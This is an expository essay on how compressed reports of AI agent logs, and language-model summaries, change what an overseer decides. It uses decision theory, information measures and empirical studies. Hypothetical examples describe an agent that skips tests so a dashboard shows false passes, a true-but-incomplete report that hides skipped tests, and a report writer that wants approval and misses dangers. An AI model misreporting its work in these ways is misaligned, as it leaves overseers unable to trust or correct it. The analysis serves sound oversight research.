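A recommendation can also keep the overseer from using what they already know. Suppose the loss is 4 again and the overseer has run an eleventh test by hand, which fails as often as the others. If the report gives the count, this test can change the decision. After two failures among the ten, a pass on the eleventh lowers the chance of a fault from 21% to 15%, and the overseer approves. If the report gives only "send back", the overseer can't tell two failures from seven. A pass on the eleventh test then leaves the chance of a fault at about 51%, so the overseer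 sends the work back. The recommendation lost nothing when the overseer had no other information, but now its compression loss is 0.035. *Social Media and Democracy* (2022) notes that Kamenica and Gentzkow's argument does not directly apply when receivers have different information of their own, although two signals are enough in that paper's model of voters.

Several decisions are less of a problem, provided the writer knows what they are. An overseer who faces both Decision 1 and Decision 2 needs two recommendations. The possible combinations are "approve and continue", "send back and continue" and "send back and stop", and each matches exactly one of the three states. Twenty yes-or-no decisions would need twenty recommendations, which would still be far shorter than most logs. But those recommendations would be little help with a later question, such as which earlier versions of the code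 to withdraw.

Finally, the overseer must be able to trust the recommendation. Suppose the writer recommends "continue" in half of the dangerous cases in Decision 2. The recommendation is then worth 0.4 instead of 0.9. A calibrated reader should keep following it until the writer misses nine dangers in ten. But the overseer needs some idea of how often the writer misses dangers, and "continue" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A report that names the failed test at least gives the overseer something to check, which matters most when the writer wants approval.

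### What the report adds to what the overseer knows

For an overseer with other sources of information, the useful quantity is what the report adds to them. Amin and colleagues write $v(H)$ for the value of what a human already knows, $v(A)$ for the value of an AI's signal alone, and $v(A,H)$ for the value of having both. The marginal value of the AI's signal is

$$v(A\mid H)=v(A,H)-v(H).$$

The ratio of a signal's marginal value to its standalone value can provably be any number from zero upwards, so testing the AI's signal by itself is a poor guide to how much it will help.

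In Decision 2, Report B is worth 0.9 alone but only 0.2 to an overseer who already has Report A, because both reports separate fine work from dangerous work. The same reports can also be useful only in combination. Suppose the overseer has to decide whether to call in an engineer, with a loss of 1 for calling one when there is no fixable fault and a loss of 0.4 for leaving a fixable fault alone. Calling one in makes sense only if the chance of a fixable fault is above 71%. Report A alone never raises that chance above 67%, and Report B alone never raises it above 22%, so each is worth nothing by itself. Together they show exactly which work has a fixable fault and are worth 0.08.

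*When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) calls two signals complements only if each makes the other more valuable in every decision, and substitutes if each makes the other less valuable in every decision, so Reports A and B are neither. Guo and colleagues give an example of two signals that are useless separately in any decision. Each is a random bit, and the state depends only on whether the bits differ. Something similar happens when an agent may have changed the message format in one or both of two programs that exchange messages. If the programs break only when exactly one of them has changed, and each independently has an even chance of having changed, a report about one program is useless to an overseer who knows nothing about the other.

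A medical example from Amin and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people, and their mistakes are independent. If one raises an alarm and the other's result is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%, probably too low to start treatment. If both raise an alarm, the chance is 83.1%, so the two signals together can change a treatment decision even though either one might never do so by itself.

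This calculation relies on the mistakes being independent. An AI-written report often draws on material the overseer has already seen, and an overseer who doesn't realise this counts the same evidence twice. Amin and colleagues model an overseer who makes this mistake when estimating a number, with squared error as the loss. A source's precision is one divided by the variance of its error. Suppose the prior and the overseer's own evidence each have a precision of 1, the report has a precision of 0.5, and the overseer already knows 70% of the evidence behind the report. Without the report, the expected loss is 0.5. An ideal reader would use the report to lower it to 0.486, but an overseer who treats the report as independent evidence would raise it to 0.512. In this model, a report always helps an overseer who makes this mistake if less than half of its evidence is shared. If more than half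 is shared, the report helps only if it is precise enough.

### Estimating the added value from past decisions

Nobody can write down everything an overseer knows, so Guo and colleagues use people's past decisions as a stand-in for that knowledge, reasoning that any information people use should eventually show up in what they decide. The complementary value of a new signal $V$ is $R(D\cup V)-R(D)$, where $R(D)$ is the best average payoff an ideal reader could get from seeing only the decisions $D$. To estimate it, they train one model to predict the state from the decisions and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal, then compare the payoffs from acting on each prediction.

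This stand-in can miss knowledge that never changes a decision. In the rare-disease example, a doctor whose own evidence never justifies treatment will always decide against it, so the record of decisions makes the doctor look completely uninformed. The AI's alarm then appears to add almost nothing, although combined with the doctor's evidence it would be enough to justify treatment. Asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions reduces this problem.

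Guo and colleagues tested the measure by having 421 people estimate house prices, first alone and then with advice from an AI model. Participants saw six features of each house, two of which the researchers had disguised so that people could make little use of them. One model used all six features, and the other used only the four undisguised ones. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's inputs so that both models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The six-feature model could add much more to people's own estimates. Its complementary value was 650 million squared dollars, against 370 million for the other model.

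Participants also saw either no explanation, a standard one listing how much each feature moved the prediction, or the standard one with highlights on features where the model could add a lot of information. The table shows how many percentage points participants' average error fell.

| Explanation | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Standard | 5.88 | 6.22 |
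| Standard with highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

Averaged over the three explanations, the six-feature model reduced errors by 6.24 points and the four-feature model by 5.96, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.555). The six-feature model, which had more to add, did clearly better only when the highlights showed people where to look. This suggests that including missing information in a report may not be enough unless the overseer can see which part is new.

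The link was also loose in existing data that Guo and colleagues analysed, covering 1,088 people and four kinds of task. The AI's advice could add the most in judging art, and people improved most there. But although it could add more on census questions than on questions about cities, people improved less than half as much on the census questions.

People often fail to use much of what an AI offers them. In another dataset, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their answer. Guo and colleagues calculated how much of the value of all the available information an ideal reader could get from the AI's predictions and from people's answers. The reader could get about 65% from the predictions, about 15% from people's first answers, and only about 30% from their revised answers.

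### Testing every threshold at once

An overseer may know the question but be unsure about the losses. If there are only two states, such as safe and dangerous, the overseer can compare two reports for every decision by checking only choices between two actions. Each such choice comes down to a threshold, the probability of danger above which the reader switches from one action to the other. On a graph of the best expected payoff against the probability of danger, each action gives a straight line, and the higher of the two lines at each point forms a bent line, or V shape, with its kink at the threshold. With more actions, the graph has more kinks, but it is still a weighted sum of V shapes plus a straight line. The straight line adds the same amount for every report, because the reader's beliefs average out to the prior. A report that does at least as well as another at every threshold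 is therefore at least as good for every decision about those two states.

We can apply this to the earlier Report C, which only errs by raising a false alarm on one in ten safe pieces of work, and Report D, which only errs by missing one in ten dangerous ones. Suppose the prior chance of danger is 10% and stopping safe work has a loss of 1. If continuing dangerous work has a loss of 10, the expected loss is 0.09 with Report C and 0.10 with Report D. If continuing dangerous work has a loss of 5 instead, the expected loss is still 0.09 with C but falls to 0.05 with D. The two reports are equal when that loss is 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 10%. Report C is better for an overseer whose threshold is below 10%, and Report D is better for one whose threshold is above it, so an overseer can choose between them without knowing the exact losses.

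Guo and colleagues used this test on five AI models that look for heart problems in chest X-rays, with thresholds 0.01 apart. VisionTransformer ranked first at every threshold, so on these data it was the best of the five whatever a doctor's losses might be. Each model also added at least 20% of the total available value to the radiologists' findings. However, the researchers used software to reduce each radiology report to positive, negative or uncertain, so some of what the models seemed to add may have been in the original text.

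The running example has three states, so the shortcut no longer covers every decision. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen 2025) shows that with three or more states, one experiment can be at least as good as another in every two-action decision without being above it in the Blackwell order. By Blackwell's theorem, it must then do worse in some decision with more actions. The shortcut still works for some of these larger decisions, such as those whose actions can be ordered so that, whatever the reader believes, the expected payoff rises up to the best action and falls after it. Choosing how many days of extra testing to require could meet this condition, but choosing which of three specialists should repair a fault probably doesn't.

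### A better report can be worse beside another source

A report that ranks higher in the Blackwell order can still be the wrong choice for an overseer who has other sources. Suppose a dashboard shows whether the code passed its final test. The test is always right when the agent runs it, but the agent skips it half the time, regardless of whether the code is faulty, and the dashboard then shows a pass. The overseer faces Decision 1 with a prior chance of 0.3 that the code is faulty. Report X repeats the dashboard's result, and Report Y records only whether the agent ran the test.

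For an overseer without the dashboard, Report X is worth 0.1 and Report Y is worth nothing, because whether the test was skipped is unrelated to the quality of the code. Report X is at least as good as Report Y for every decision this overseer could face. For an overseer with the dashboard, Report X adds nothing and Report Y adds 0.25, because Report Y shows which passes to believe.

The tables of the two reports can't show this. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) explain in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* that a table of probabilities in each state doesn't determine how much two signals reveal together. They therefore describe a signal by what it shows for each combination of the state and a random number that all the signals share. This description also determines how often different signals are wrong in the same way.

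Using this description, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, worked out when one signal is at least as valuable as another, whatever the decision and whatever else the reader has seen. Every realisation of the better signal must either reveal the state or refine the other signal, that is, tell the reader exactly what the other signal would have shown. *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) explains why this condition is sufficient. A reader who knows what the other signal would have shown can copy any strategy based on it, and a reader who knows the state doesn't need the other signal. Report X fails the condition because a pass reveals neither whether the code is sound nor whether the agent ran the test.

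The timing of other information matters too. Whitmeyer and Williams adapt an example in which it is better to see the weaker of two signals first. Applied to an overseer, the example starts with work that has an 80% chance of being sound and should be approved only if that chance rises above about 91%. One report is right three times in four and the other two times in three, and their errors are independent. Once both have been read, approval is justified only if both are favourable. The overseer therefore rejects the work immediately if the first report is unfavourable, and otherwise waits for the second, provided the delay does little harm. The final decisions are the same in either order, but starting with the weaker report means waiting less often, because it is favourable 60% of the time and the stronger one 65%.

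The condition that Brooks and colleagues found gives report designers a simple rule. A new format that keeps everything in the old one and adds to it can't be worse for an ideal reader, whatever else that reader knows. A format that replaces the old one has no such guarantee, even if it does better whenever the two formats are compared on their own. This standard is very demanding because it has to hold whatever other sources the reader has. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) describes a weaker comparison that fixes what the decision-maker has already seen. It suits an overseer with a known dashboard, who only needs to know which report adds more to it.

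## Measuring how much a report has lost

A company that picks one summariser for many teams can't work out how useful its reports will be for every decision those teams face, so researchers often score reports with a single number that doesn't depend on the decision. Two such numbers, mutual information and deficiency, have proven links to decisions, but either can rank the worse of two reports higher.

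### Counting bits

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of the state is $H(\omega)=-\sum_\omega p(\omega)\log_2 p(\omega)$, which comes to 1.157 bits for the prior of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Mutual information is the average amount by which a report lowers that entropy:

$$I(\omega;r)=H(\omega)-H(\omega\mid r).$$

The record in the running example removes all the uncertainty, so it carries 1.157 bits about the state. Report A leaves uncertainty only after "problem", which comes up 30% of the time. A fixable problem is then twice as likely as a dangerous one, which gives an entropy of 0.918 bits. On average, Report A leaves about 0.28 bits of uncertainty and carries 0.881. Report B leaves about 0.69 bits, all of it after "no danger", and carries 0.469.

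Rewriting a signal without another look at the state cannot increase its mutual information with the state (the data-processing inequality). A garbling therefore never carries more bits than the original, but a signal with fewer bits is not necessarily a garbling. Report A carries nearly twice as many bits as Report B, yet it is worth only 0.7 in Decision 2, while B is worth 0.9. Report A lacks 0.28 bits about whether a problem is dangerous, which is all that matters in Decision 2, whereas the 0.69 bits missing from Report B are about whether safe work is fine or fixable, and the agent should continue in both cases. Entropy weights each distinction by how uncertain the reader is about it, regardless of the losses involved.

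*On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) shows that mutual information measures a report's value for one particular decision. The reader assigns a probability to every possible state, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true state. The best answer is the posterior, and its expected loss is the entropy that remains after reading the report. The report's value is the reduction in expected loss, which equals the mutual information between the report and the state. Someone who picks the summariser with the highest mutual information is therefore picking the best one for a forecaster with this loss, but an overseer deciding whether to stop an agent may need something quite different.

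### What mutual information guarantees about errors

Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *COSMIC*, used mutual information to score summarisers when nobody knows what the summaries are for. They measured it between the source text $T$ and the summary $S$, so it also counts bits that no decision depends on. A task in their framework is a question with a fixed set of answers, and the source text determines the correct one. The error rate $P_e$ is how often the best guess from the summary is wrong. They proved that

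$$R^{-1}\big(I(T;S)\big)\;\le\;P_e\;\le\;1-\kappa\,e^{I(T;S)},$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the summary and information is in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of them).

For the upper bound, let $H(T\mid S)$ be the uncertainty about the source that remains after reading the summary. A reader can't be more uncertain about the answer than about the whole text, and someone with uncertainty $h$ about an answer can guess it with probability at least $e^{-h}$. The error rate is therefore at most $1-e^{-H(T\mid S)}$, which is the same as the right-hand side above. The lower bound comes from the data-processing inequality, because a guess can't carry more information about the answer than the summary carries about the text. $R^{-1}$ gives the smallest error possible with that much information. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, the lower bound is equivalent to

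$$I(T;S)\;\ge\;\log m-H_b(P_e)-P_e\log(m-1),$$

where $H_b(P_e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $P_e$.

Both bounds fall as mutual information rises, but for real summaries they are very far apart. The upper bound guarantees an error rate below 50% only when less than one bit of uncertainty remains about the entire source, at which point the reader could almost reconstruct it word for word. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, the lower bound drops to zero once the summary carries one bit. A typical summary carries far more than one bit and leaves out far more than one, so the bounds allow almost any error rate.

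Even narrower bounds don't show which of two reports is better for a decision. In the running example, we can treat the record as a text that names the state and ask whether the work is dangerous. The bounds allow an error rate of 0 to 17% with Report A and 0 to 38% with Report B. The actual rates are 10% with Report A and 0% with Report B, so Report B is better for this decision despite its higher upper bound.

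To estimate mutual information, Darrin and colleagues converted each source and summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then fitted a mixture of four bell-shaped distributions to estimate the uncertainty of the source embeddings with and without the summaries. They tested the method on summarisers of the time, such as BART and PEGASUS, using three collections of English news. For the downstream tasks, they ran four classifiers, including sentiment and emotion classifiers, on the sources and the summaries.

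Estimated mutual information correlated at 0.56 to 0.63 with how well the summaries preserved the classifiers' labels. BERTScore, an existing measure of similarity in meaning, did slightly better on all four tasks, at 0.58 to 0.75. The new measure did pick out badly mismatched summarisers, such as one trained on scientific papers. Darrin and colleagues warn that a summary could score well because of subtle patterns that identify the source but mean nothing to a human reader.

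### Summaries that one model writes for another

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) applied mutual information to pairs of language models. A small model, the compressor, summarises a long document, and a larger one, the predictor, answers a question from the summary. In the main tests, the compressor received the question with instructions not to answer it.

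Their estimator compares how likely a summary is given its own document with how likely it is on average across a set of $N$ documents:

$$\hat I=\text{average of }\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}p(z\mid x_l)},$$

where $x$ is the document that produced summary $z$. The sum in the denominator includes $x$ itself, so the ratio can't exceed $N$ and the estimate can't exceed $\log N$. For the question-answering datasets $N$ was 20, which gives a ceiling of 4.3 bits, just enough to identify one document among twenty. On LongHealth, a set of synthetic patient files, the largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 compressors reached this ceiling. On FinanceBench, which uses company filings, models with 3 billion parameters already did.

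A summary can therefore get the top score by making clear which document it came from, even if it omits what the reader needs. In one LongHealth case, the question was where a patient's cancer had spread. The summary gave her name, date of birth and treatment history but reduced most of the affected organs to "multiple metastases", so the predictor couldn't list them. Omitted details of this kind made up 30.4% of compressor errors. In another 36.3%, the summary contained a wrong answer, and in the other 33.3% it contained no answer.

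On LongHealth, replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 compressor with a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by about 60%. The larger compressor's summaries were 4.6 times shorter and carried 5.5 times as many bits per token (a token is a word or part of one). Increasing the predictor from 70 billion to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy by at most 12%. Asking compressors for three, six or nine sentences made little difference to accuracy or the estimated bits. In a system for writing research reports, compressors with only 3 billion parameters recovered 99% of a leading model's score at 26% of the cost. These results are good reasons to spend more on the model that writes the summary.

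Besides the scientific papers in QASPER, the tests used chat logs from WildChat and web pages from FineWeb. On FineWeb, mutual information and perplexity had a correlation of −0.84. Perplexity measures how unexpected a model finds the correct answer, so summaries with higher mutual information went with better predictions. But this correlation is across Llama compressors of different sizes, and larger models tend to be better at everything involved in summarising. It doesn't show that, of two summaries by equally capable models, the one with higher mutual information is the better guide to a decision. The tests also counted every wrong answer equally, whereas an overseer may care far more about one kind of mistake.

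### More bits and a worse decision

A report can carry more bits because it is more sensitive to detail and still be worse for a decision. Rauh and colleagues proved this for signals that differ only by coarse-graining, which means replacing the state with a broader category before producing the signal. Their example has one dangerous state and two kinds of safe work. The detailed report raises an alarm with the probabilities in the third column below. To coarse-grain it, when the work is safe, we ignore which kind it is, pick one of the two kinds at random, and raise an alarm with that kind's probability.

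| State | Prior | Alarm, detailed report | Alarm, coarse report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, first kind | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Safe, second kind | 3/8 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Dangerous | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

At this prior, the detailed report carries 0.66 bits about the state and the coarse one 0.31. Yet, as we saw earlier, the coarse report does better in a decision that rewards recognising dangerous work and the first kind of safe work. Both reports raise an alarm for all dangerous work, so the reader has to treat no alarm as a sign of the first kind of safe work. This correctly identifies two thirds of that safe work with the coarse report, but only one third with the detailed report.

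Rauh and colleagues also state that the detailed report carries at least as many bits at every prior. This is true only if someone redoes the coarse-graining for each prior. Suppose the table stays fixed, and an overseer has ruled out the second kind of safe work and thinks the other two states equally likely. The detailed report then carries 0.19 bits and the coarse one 0.46. Even an advantage in bits at every prior would not guarantee that the detailed report is higher in the Blackwell order, because Körner and Marton showed in 1975 that a signal can have that advantage without being higher.

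Another measure in bits, unique information, does respect the order. It is the smallest amount that one signal could add to another, given how each relates to the state separately, and it is zero exactly when the first signal is a garbling of the second. In the running example, Report A has 0.69 bits that B lacks and B has 0.28 bits that A lacks, so neither is a garbling of the other. But the overseer can't conclude from these numbers that B is the better report for Decision 2.

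### Deficiency

Lucien Le Cam introduced deficiency in 1964 to measure how far one experiment is from being able to reproduce another. Suppose someone with only the report, whose table is $Q$, tries to write a fake record using a table $M$. The fake records have table $QM$, while the real ones have table $P$. Total variation distance measures the error in each state:

$$\mathrm{TV}_\omega=\tfrac12\sum_x\big|(QM)(x\mid\omega)-P(x\mid\omega)\big|.$$

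This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two tables give to any event in that state. The deficiency of the report is the error in the worst state under the best possible $M$:

$$\delta=\min_M\max_\omega \mathrm{TV}_\omega.$$

It is zero exactly when the report is sufficient.

Deficiency limits the compression loss of any decision whose losses lie in a range of width $K$. Let $g_\omega(x)$ be the expected loss, in state $\omega$, of a reader who sees record $x$ and uses the best rule. Someone with the report can write a fake record and apply the same rule to it. Their extra expected loss in that state is

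$$\sum_x\big[(QM)(x\mid\omega)-P(x\mid\omega)\big]\,g_\omega(x)\;\le\;K\,\mathrm{TV}_\omega.$$

The inequality holds because faking the record shifts a total probability of $\mathrm{TV}_\omega$ from some records to others, and the losses attached to any two records differ by at most $K$. Averaging over the prior gives

$$V(P)-V(Q)\;\le\;K\min_M\sum_\omega p(\omega)\,\mathrm{TV}_\omega\;\le\;K\delta.$$

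In the middle expression, $K$ multiplies the prior-weighted deficiency, which is the version van Rooyen uses. *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) shows that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, $\delta$ equals the largest compression loss over all decisions and priors, so no smaller multiple of $\delta$ would bound the loss for every decision.

In the running example, both reports have a worst-state deficiency of 0.5. When Report A reads "problem", the forger has to guess whether the record was "fixable" or "dangerous", and tossing a coin best limits the worst case. Under the prior-weighted version, the forger does better by always writing "fixable". This is wrong only for the 10% of work that is dangerous, so Report A's deficiency is 0.1. When Report B reads "no danger", the forger always writes "fine", which is wrong for the 20% of work that is fixable, so Report B's deficiency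 is 0.2.

The losses range over 4 in Decision 1 and over 10 in Decision 2, which gives these bounds:

| | Bound, Decision 1 | Actual compression loss | Bound, Decision 2 | Actual compression loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Report B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0 |

The bounds for Decision 2 are too loose to be useful, because even an overseer with no report loses only 0.9 more than one with the record. They also rank the two reports in the wrong order. When the record reveals the state, prior-weighted deficiency equals the expected loss in a decision where the reader must name the state and every wrong answer has a loss of 1. Like mutual information, it is the right measure for one decision and only a rough guide to others.

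We can improve the bound by using a separate range of losses for each state. In Decision 2 the range is 10 for dangerous work but only 1 otherwise, so the forger with Report A now does better by writing "dangerous" after "problem". The bound for A then falls to 0.2, which matches the actual loss. The bound for B also falls to 0.2, but B's actual loss is zero.

If both tables are known, linear programming gives the prior-weighted deficiency. *A Theory of Feature Learning* (2015) proposes minimising it when designers have to choose a summary without knowing the loss. Without such tables for real logs, deficiency is more useful for reasoning about reports than for scoring them.

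### When a rare state is very costly

A report with a small prior-weighted deficiency can still lead to a very large loss. Suppose one piece of work in a thousand corrupts an organisation's backups and the rest is sound. The record always shows which, but the overseer gets a blank page. A forger could write "sound" every time and be wrong once in a thousand, so the blank page has a prior-weighted deficiency of 0.001. It loses only 0.011 bits. Now suppose the loss is 10,000 if the overseer lets the agent continue after it has corrupted the backups, and 20 if the overseer stops sound work. With a blank page, continuing has an expected loss of 10 and stopping has one of about 20, so the overseer continues. The compression loss is 10, which equals the upper bound.

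The worst-state deficiency does show how much a blank page loses, because it is 0.5 however rare the corruption is. But a report that misses only one corruption in a hundred has a worst-state deficiency of about 0.01, and whether that is acceptable depends on the losses. Wang points out that rescaling the payoffs can make any positive gap in value as large as we like. An overseer who worries about rare disasters therefore has to estimate how bad they would be and check separately how often reports miss them.

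### The shortest report for a tolerable loss

Bits are more useful once the overseer has fixed the decision and wants to know how much a report must contain. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) traces the method, rate-distortion theory, to Claude Shannon's work in 1959. Shannon asked how few bits are enough to reconstruct a signal within a set average error, called the distortion. For an overseer, the natural distortion is $c(a,x)$, the extra expected loss from taking action $a$ when the record is $x$. The smallest number of bits that keeps the average extra loss at or below $D$ is

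$$R(D)=\min_{q(a\mid x)} I(x;a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x,a}\Pr(x)\,q(a\mid x)\,c(a,x)\le D.$$

*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) develops this approach for a system that must act on compressed evidence. In the running example, a report needs 0.881 bits to lose nothing relevant to Decision 1 and 0.469 bits to lose nothing relevant to Decision 2. Reports A and B carry exactly these amounts, respectively.

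An overseer who accepts a small loss can manage with less. The table compares four ways of reporting for Decision 2.

| Report | Expected loss | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Report B, with no mistakes | 0 | 0.469 |
| Misses one danger in ten, no false alarms | 0.1 | 0.390 |
| Misses no danger, false alarm for one safe piece of work in nine | 0.1 | 0.269 |
| No report | 0.9 | 0 |

The two reports with mistakes have the same expected loss, but the one with false alarms needs far fewer bits. It is almost as short as possible for that loss, since $R(0.1)$ is 0.268. With these losses, a writer who has to save space should accept some false alarms and never miss a danger.

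Shannon's theorem states that codes exist with rates as close to $R(D)$ as we like and that none can do better. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) provides a computer-checked version. But codes come close to the limit only when they encode many cases together. A thousand pieces of work need about 268 bits in total for an average loss of 0.1 per piece, while a separate yes-or-no flag for each piece takes a thousand bits. The limit also counts distinctions rather than words, so a report that people can understand will be much longer.

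An overseer may want to limit the loss in every case, not just on average. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proves that the agent's memory must then carry at least $\log_2 N$ bits, where $N$ is the size of the largest set of histories in which no two share an action that is close enough to the best for both. Twenty independent yes-or-no decisions, each with a serious loss for a mistake, give $2^{20}$ such histories, so no report shorter than 20 bits can be safe for all of them.

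Designers of AI agents face the same problem when they shorten an agent's history to fit its memory. *FOCUS* (2026) adds a penalty for length to a penalty for any change in what the agent would do next. The second penalty is easier to estimate than a loss, but it ignores how much harm each change does. Counting decision flips, as *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) does for summaries of financial documents, has the same weakness.

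All these methods require knowing which decision comes next. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) notes that developers usually test a compressor on the question it compressed for, even though the shortened text must also serve later questions. *Argus* instead chooses, within a size limit, the summary that minimizes the average loss over the decisions that might follow plus a penalty for reading effort. An agent's failed attempts belong in that summary only if they change what to do next. In the running example, suppose there is room for only one of the two reports, and both take the same effort to read. If each decision is equally likely to come next, the average loss is 0.1 with Report A and 0.35 with Report B. Report B is better only if the chance of Decision 2 is above seven in nine.

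## What language models leave out when they compress

Researchers can measure what a summary loses without the summariser's table of probabilities. They show a reader a document, then its summary, and count how often the reader's decision changes. Most such studies use financial filings, medical cases, product reviews or scientific papers. The model that writes these summaries has nothing to gain from the reader's decision, so any loss comes from compression rather than an interest in the outcome.

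### Investment decisions before and after compression

*When Summaries Distort Decisions*, published in June 2026, reports the most direct test. A language model compressed management's discussion of results from 300 quarterly filings, and 297 transcripts of calls in which executives present their earnings, into 20 bullet points per document, about 4% of the original length. All the documents came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than human investors, then read either the original or the bullet points and estimated the probabilities that the company's shares would lose more than 5% in the next quarter, gain more than 5%, or end up in between.

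The researchers define information fidelity as how well a summary preserves the reader's decision. Fidelity is high when a decision model gives nearly the same probabilities after the compressed text as after the source, averaged over three readings of each. One measure of the loss is the proportion of documents with a decision flip, where the most probable outcome changes. The other is the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which also includes shifts too small to change the decision. Both measures use the model's probabilities from the source as the standard, so a flip could bring its prediction closer to how the shares later performed.

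Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also had the decision models read the originals again. Rereading flipped 7.0% of decisions on filings and 5.7% on earnings calls. Plain summaries by GPT-5.4 mini flipped 31.5% and 24.9%, so random variation between readings accounts for less than a quarter of those flips. In a smaller test with summaries of 5 to 40 bullet points, longer summaries shifted the models' beliefs less, but decisions still flipped much more often than they did on rereading.

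To find out what the summaries left out, the researchers split the documents into single facts and had a model sort them into three kinds. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts are the caveats, comparisons and offsetting details that help a reader interpret the headline facts. The rest are boilerplate. Context facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. The drop was smaller for earnings calls, which are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullet points.

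The researchers then restored the missing context to the summaries that had flipped a decision. For filings, this reversed 37% of the flips. A borderline decision may flip back after almost any change to the text, so the researchers also tried adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts instead, which reversed only 16 to 19%. For earnings calls, context reversed 33% of the flips and the other facts reversed 19 to 27%. Missing context is evidently one cause of the flips, but most remained after it was restored. The test also favoured context somewhat, because the sorting instructions defined it as facts that would change how a reader interprets a headline.

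Different summarisers lost different things. When two of the four tested summarised the same document, their summaries led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. Some tended to push decisions towards predicting a fall in the share price and others towards predicting a rise. In one earnings call, executives of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said they could not yet quantify the opportunity from a missile defence project called Golden Dome, and warned of possible further problems with older programmes. GPT-5.4 mini listed Golden Dome among the main new sources of growth and omitted the warning, while DeepSeek V4 Flash kept both the warning and the caveat about Golden Dome. Gemini was neutral when given the original call or DeepSeek's summary, but predicted a rise when given GPT-5.4 mini's.

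### Why an accurate summary can change the decision

Omitting a qualifier does harm when it makes records that require different actions look the same. Suppose an overseer faces Decision 1, whether to approve an agent's work, and no test has failed. In 80% of such cases, the tests covered the code the agent changed, and the chance of a fault is 5%. In the other 20%, the agent skipped the tests for that code, and the chance of a fault is 50%. An overseer who reads the log approves the first group and sends back the second. If the report for both groups is "no test failed", the chance of a fault given that report is 14%, which is below the 20% limit, so an overseer who reads only the report approves both groups. This changes the decision in one case in five, and the compression loss is 0.3.

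The report is true in every case, so a factual accuracy check, which looks for support in the record for each statement, would give it a perfect score. Comparing the report with one record can't reveal the compression loss, because that loss depends on which other records would have led to the same report. The check can also penalise harmless mistakes. A wrong running time for the tests lowers a report's accuracy score but doesn't make the overseer's decision any worse.

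Fluency is an even weaker guide, because a reader can judge it without opening the record. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources included very long documents, scientific papers, sets of news articles and European laws. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities, without knowing who had written it. The human summaries, though shorter, scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies overrated models by asking only which summary people preferred, since people can prefer a smooth summary despite its omissions.

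The same work shows how an accuracy check can penalise useful information. In one task, people and models summarised scientific papers for the public. When the researchers checked claims only against the source paper, the human summaries scored below the models' average. When they also checked against outside knowledge, the human summaries came out ahead, because the human writers had added correct explanations that the papers didn't contain.

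Ratings of informativeness come closer to what an overseer needs, but the raters judge what is important in general. In the skipped-tests example, the missing detail might be one line among hundreds, and a rater who didn't know about the approval decision could reasonably think it minor.

### Tests with human readers

Decisions that flip among model readers may not flip among people. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 36 medical students make treatment decisions on 800 texts. Three students read each text and decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in for a visit, and whether the patient needed tests or other resources. For 100 of the cases, two copies of GPT-4 turned the written case into a conversation by playing doctor and patient. GPT-4 then rewrote the patient's answers as a short third-person account. No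 student saw two versions of the same case.

Students who read the rewritten accounts recommended care at home over 30% more often than those who read the original cases, and recommended tests and other resources about 20% less often. GPT-4 had instructions not to change any content in the final rewriting, so much of the loss probably happened earlier. The model playing the patient answered only what the model playing the doctor asked. If the doctor model never asked about a symptom, that symptom could not reach the summary, and readers could not tell whether the patient had it.

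The students also agreed with each other less when they read the summaries. We should expect this if the summaries held less evidence, because each reader's belief then stays closer to their own prior, and priors differ. The dataset has no correct answers for these decisions, so we can't tell from the study whether the students' decisions got worse. Even ideal readers might recommend home care more often after a loss of detail, if grouping cases that now look alike put more of them on the home-care side of the readers' threshold.

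Four language models made the same decisions, and the change of format hardly affected their overall recommendations. On other cases in the dataset, these models almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended resources, so their stability may reflect a fixed tendency more than careful reading. Still, testing these summaries only on models would have missed a large effect on people. The flip rates for financial documents could similarly understate or overstate how often human investors would change their decisions.

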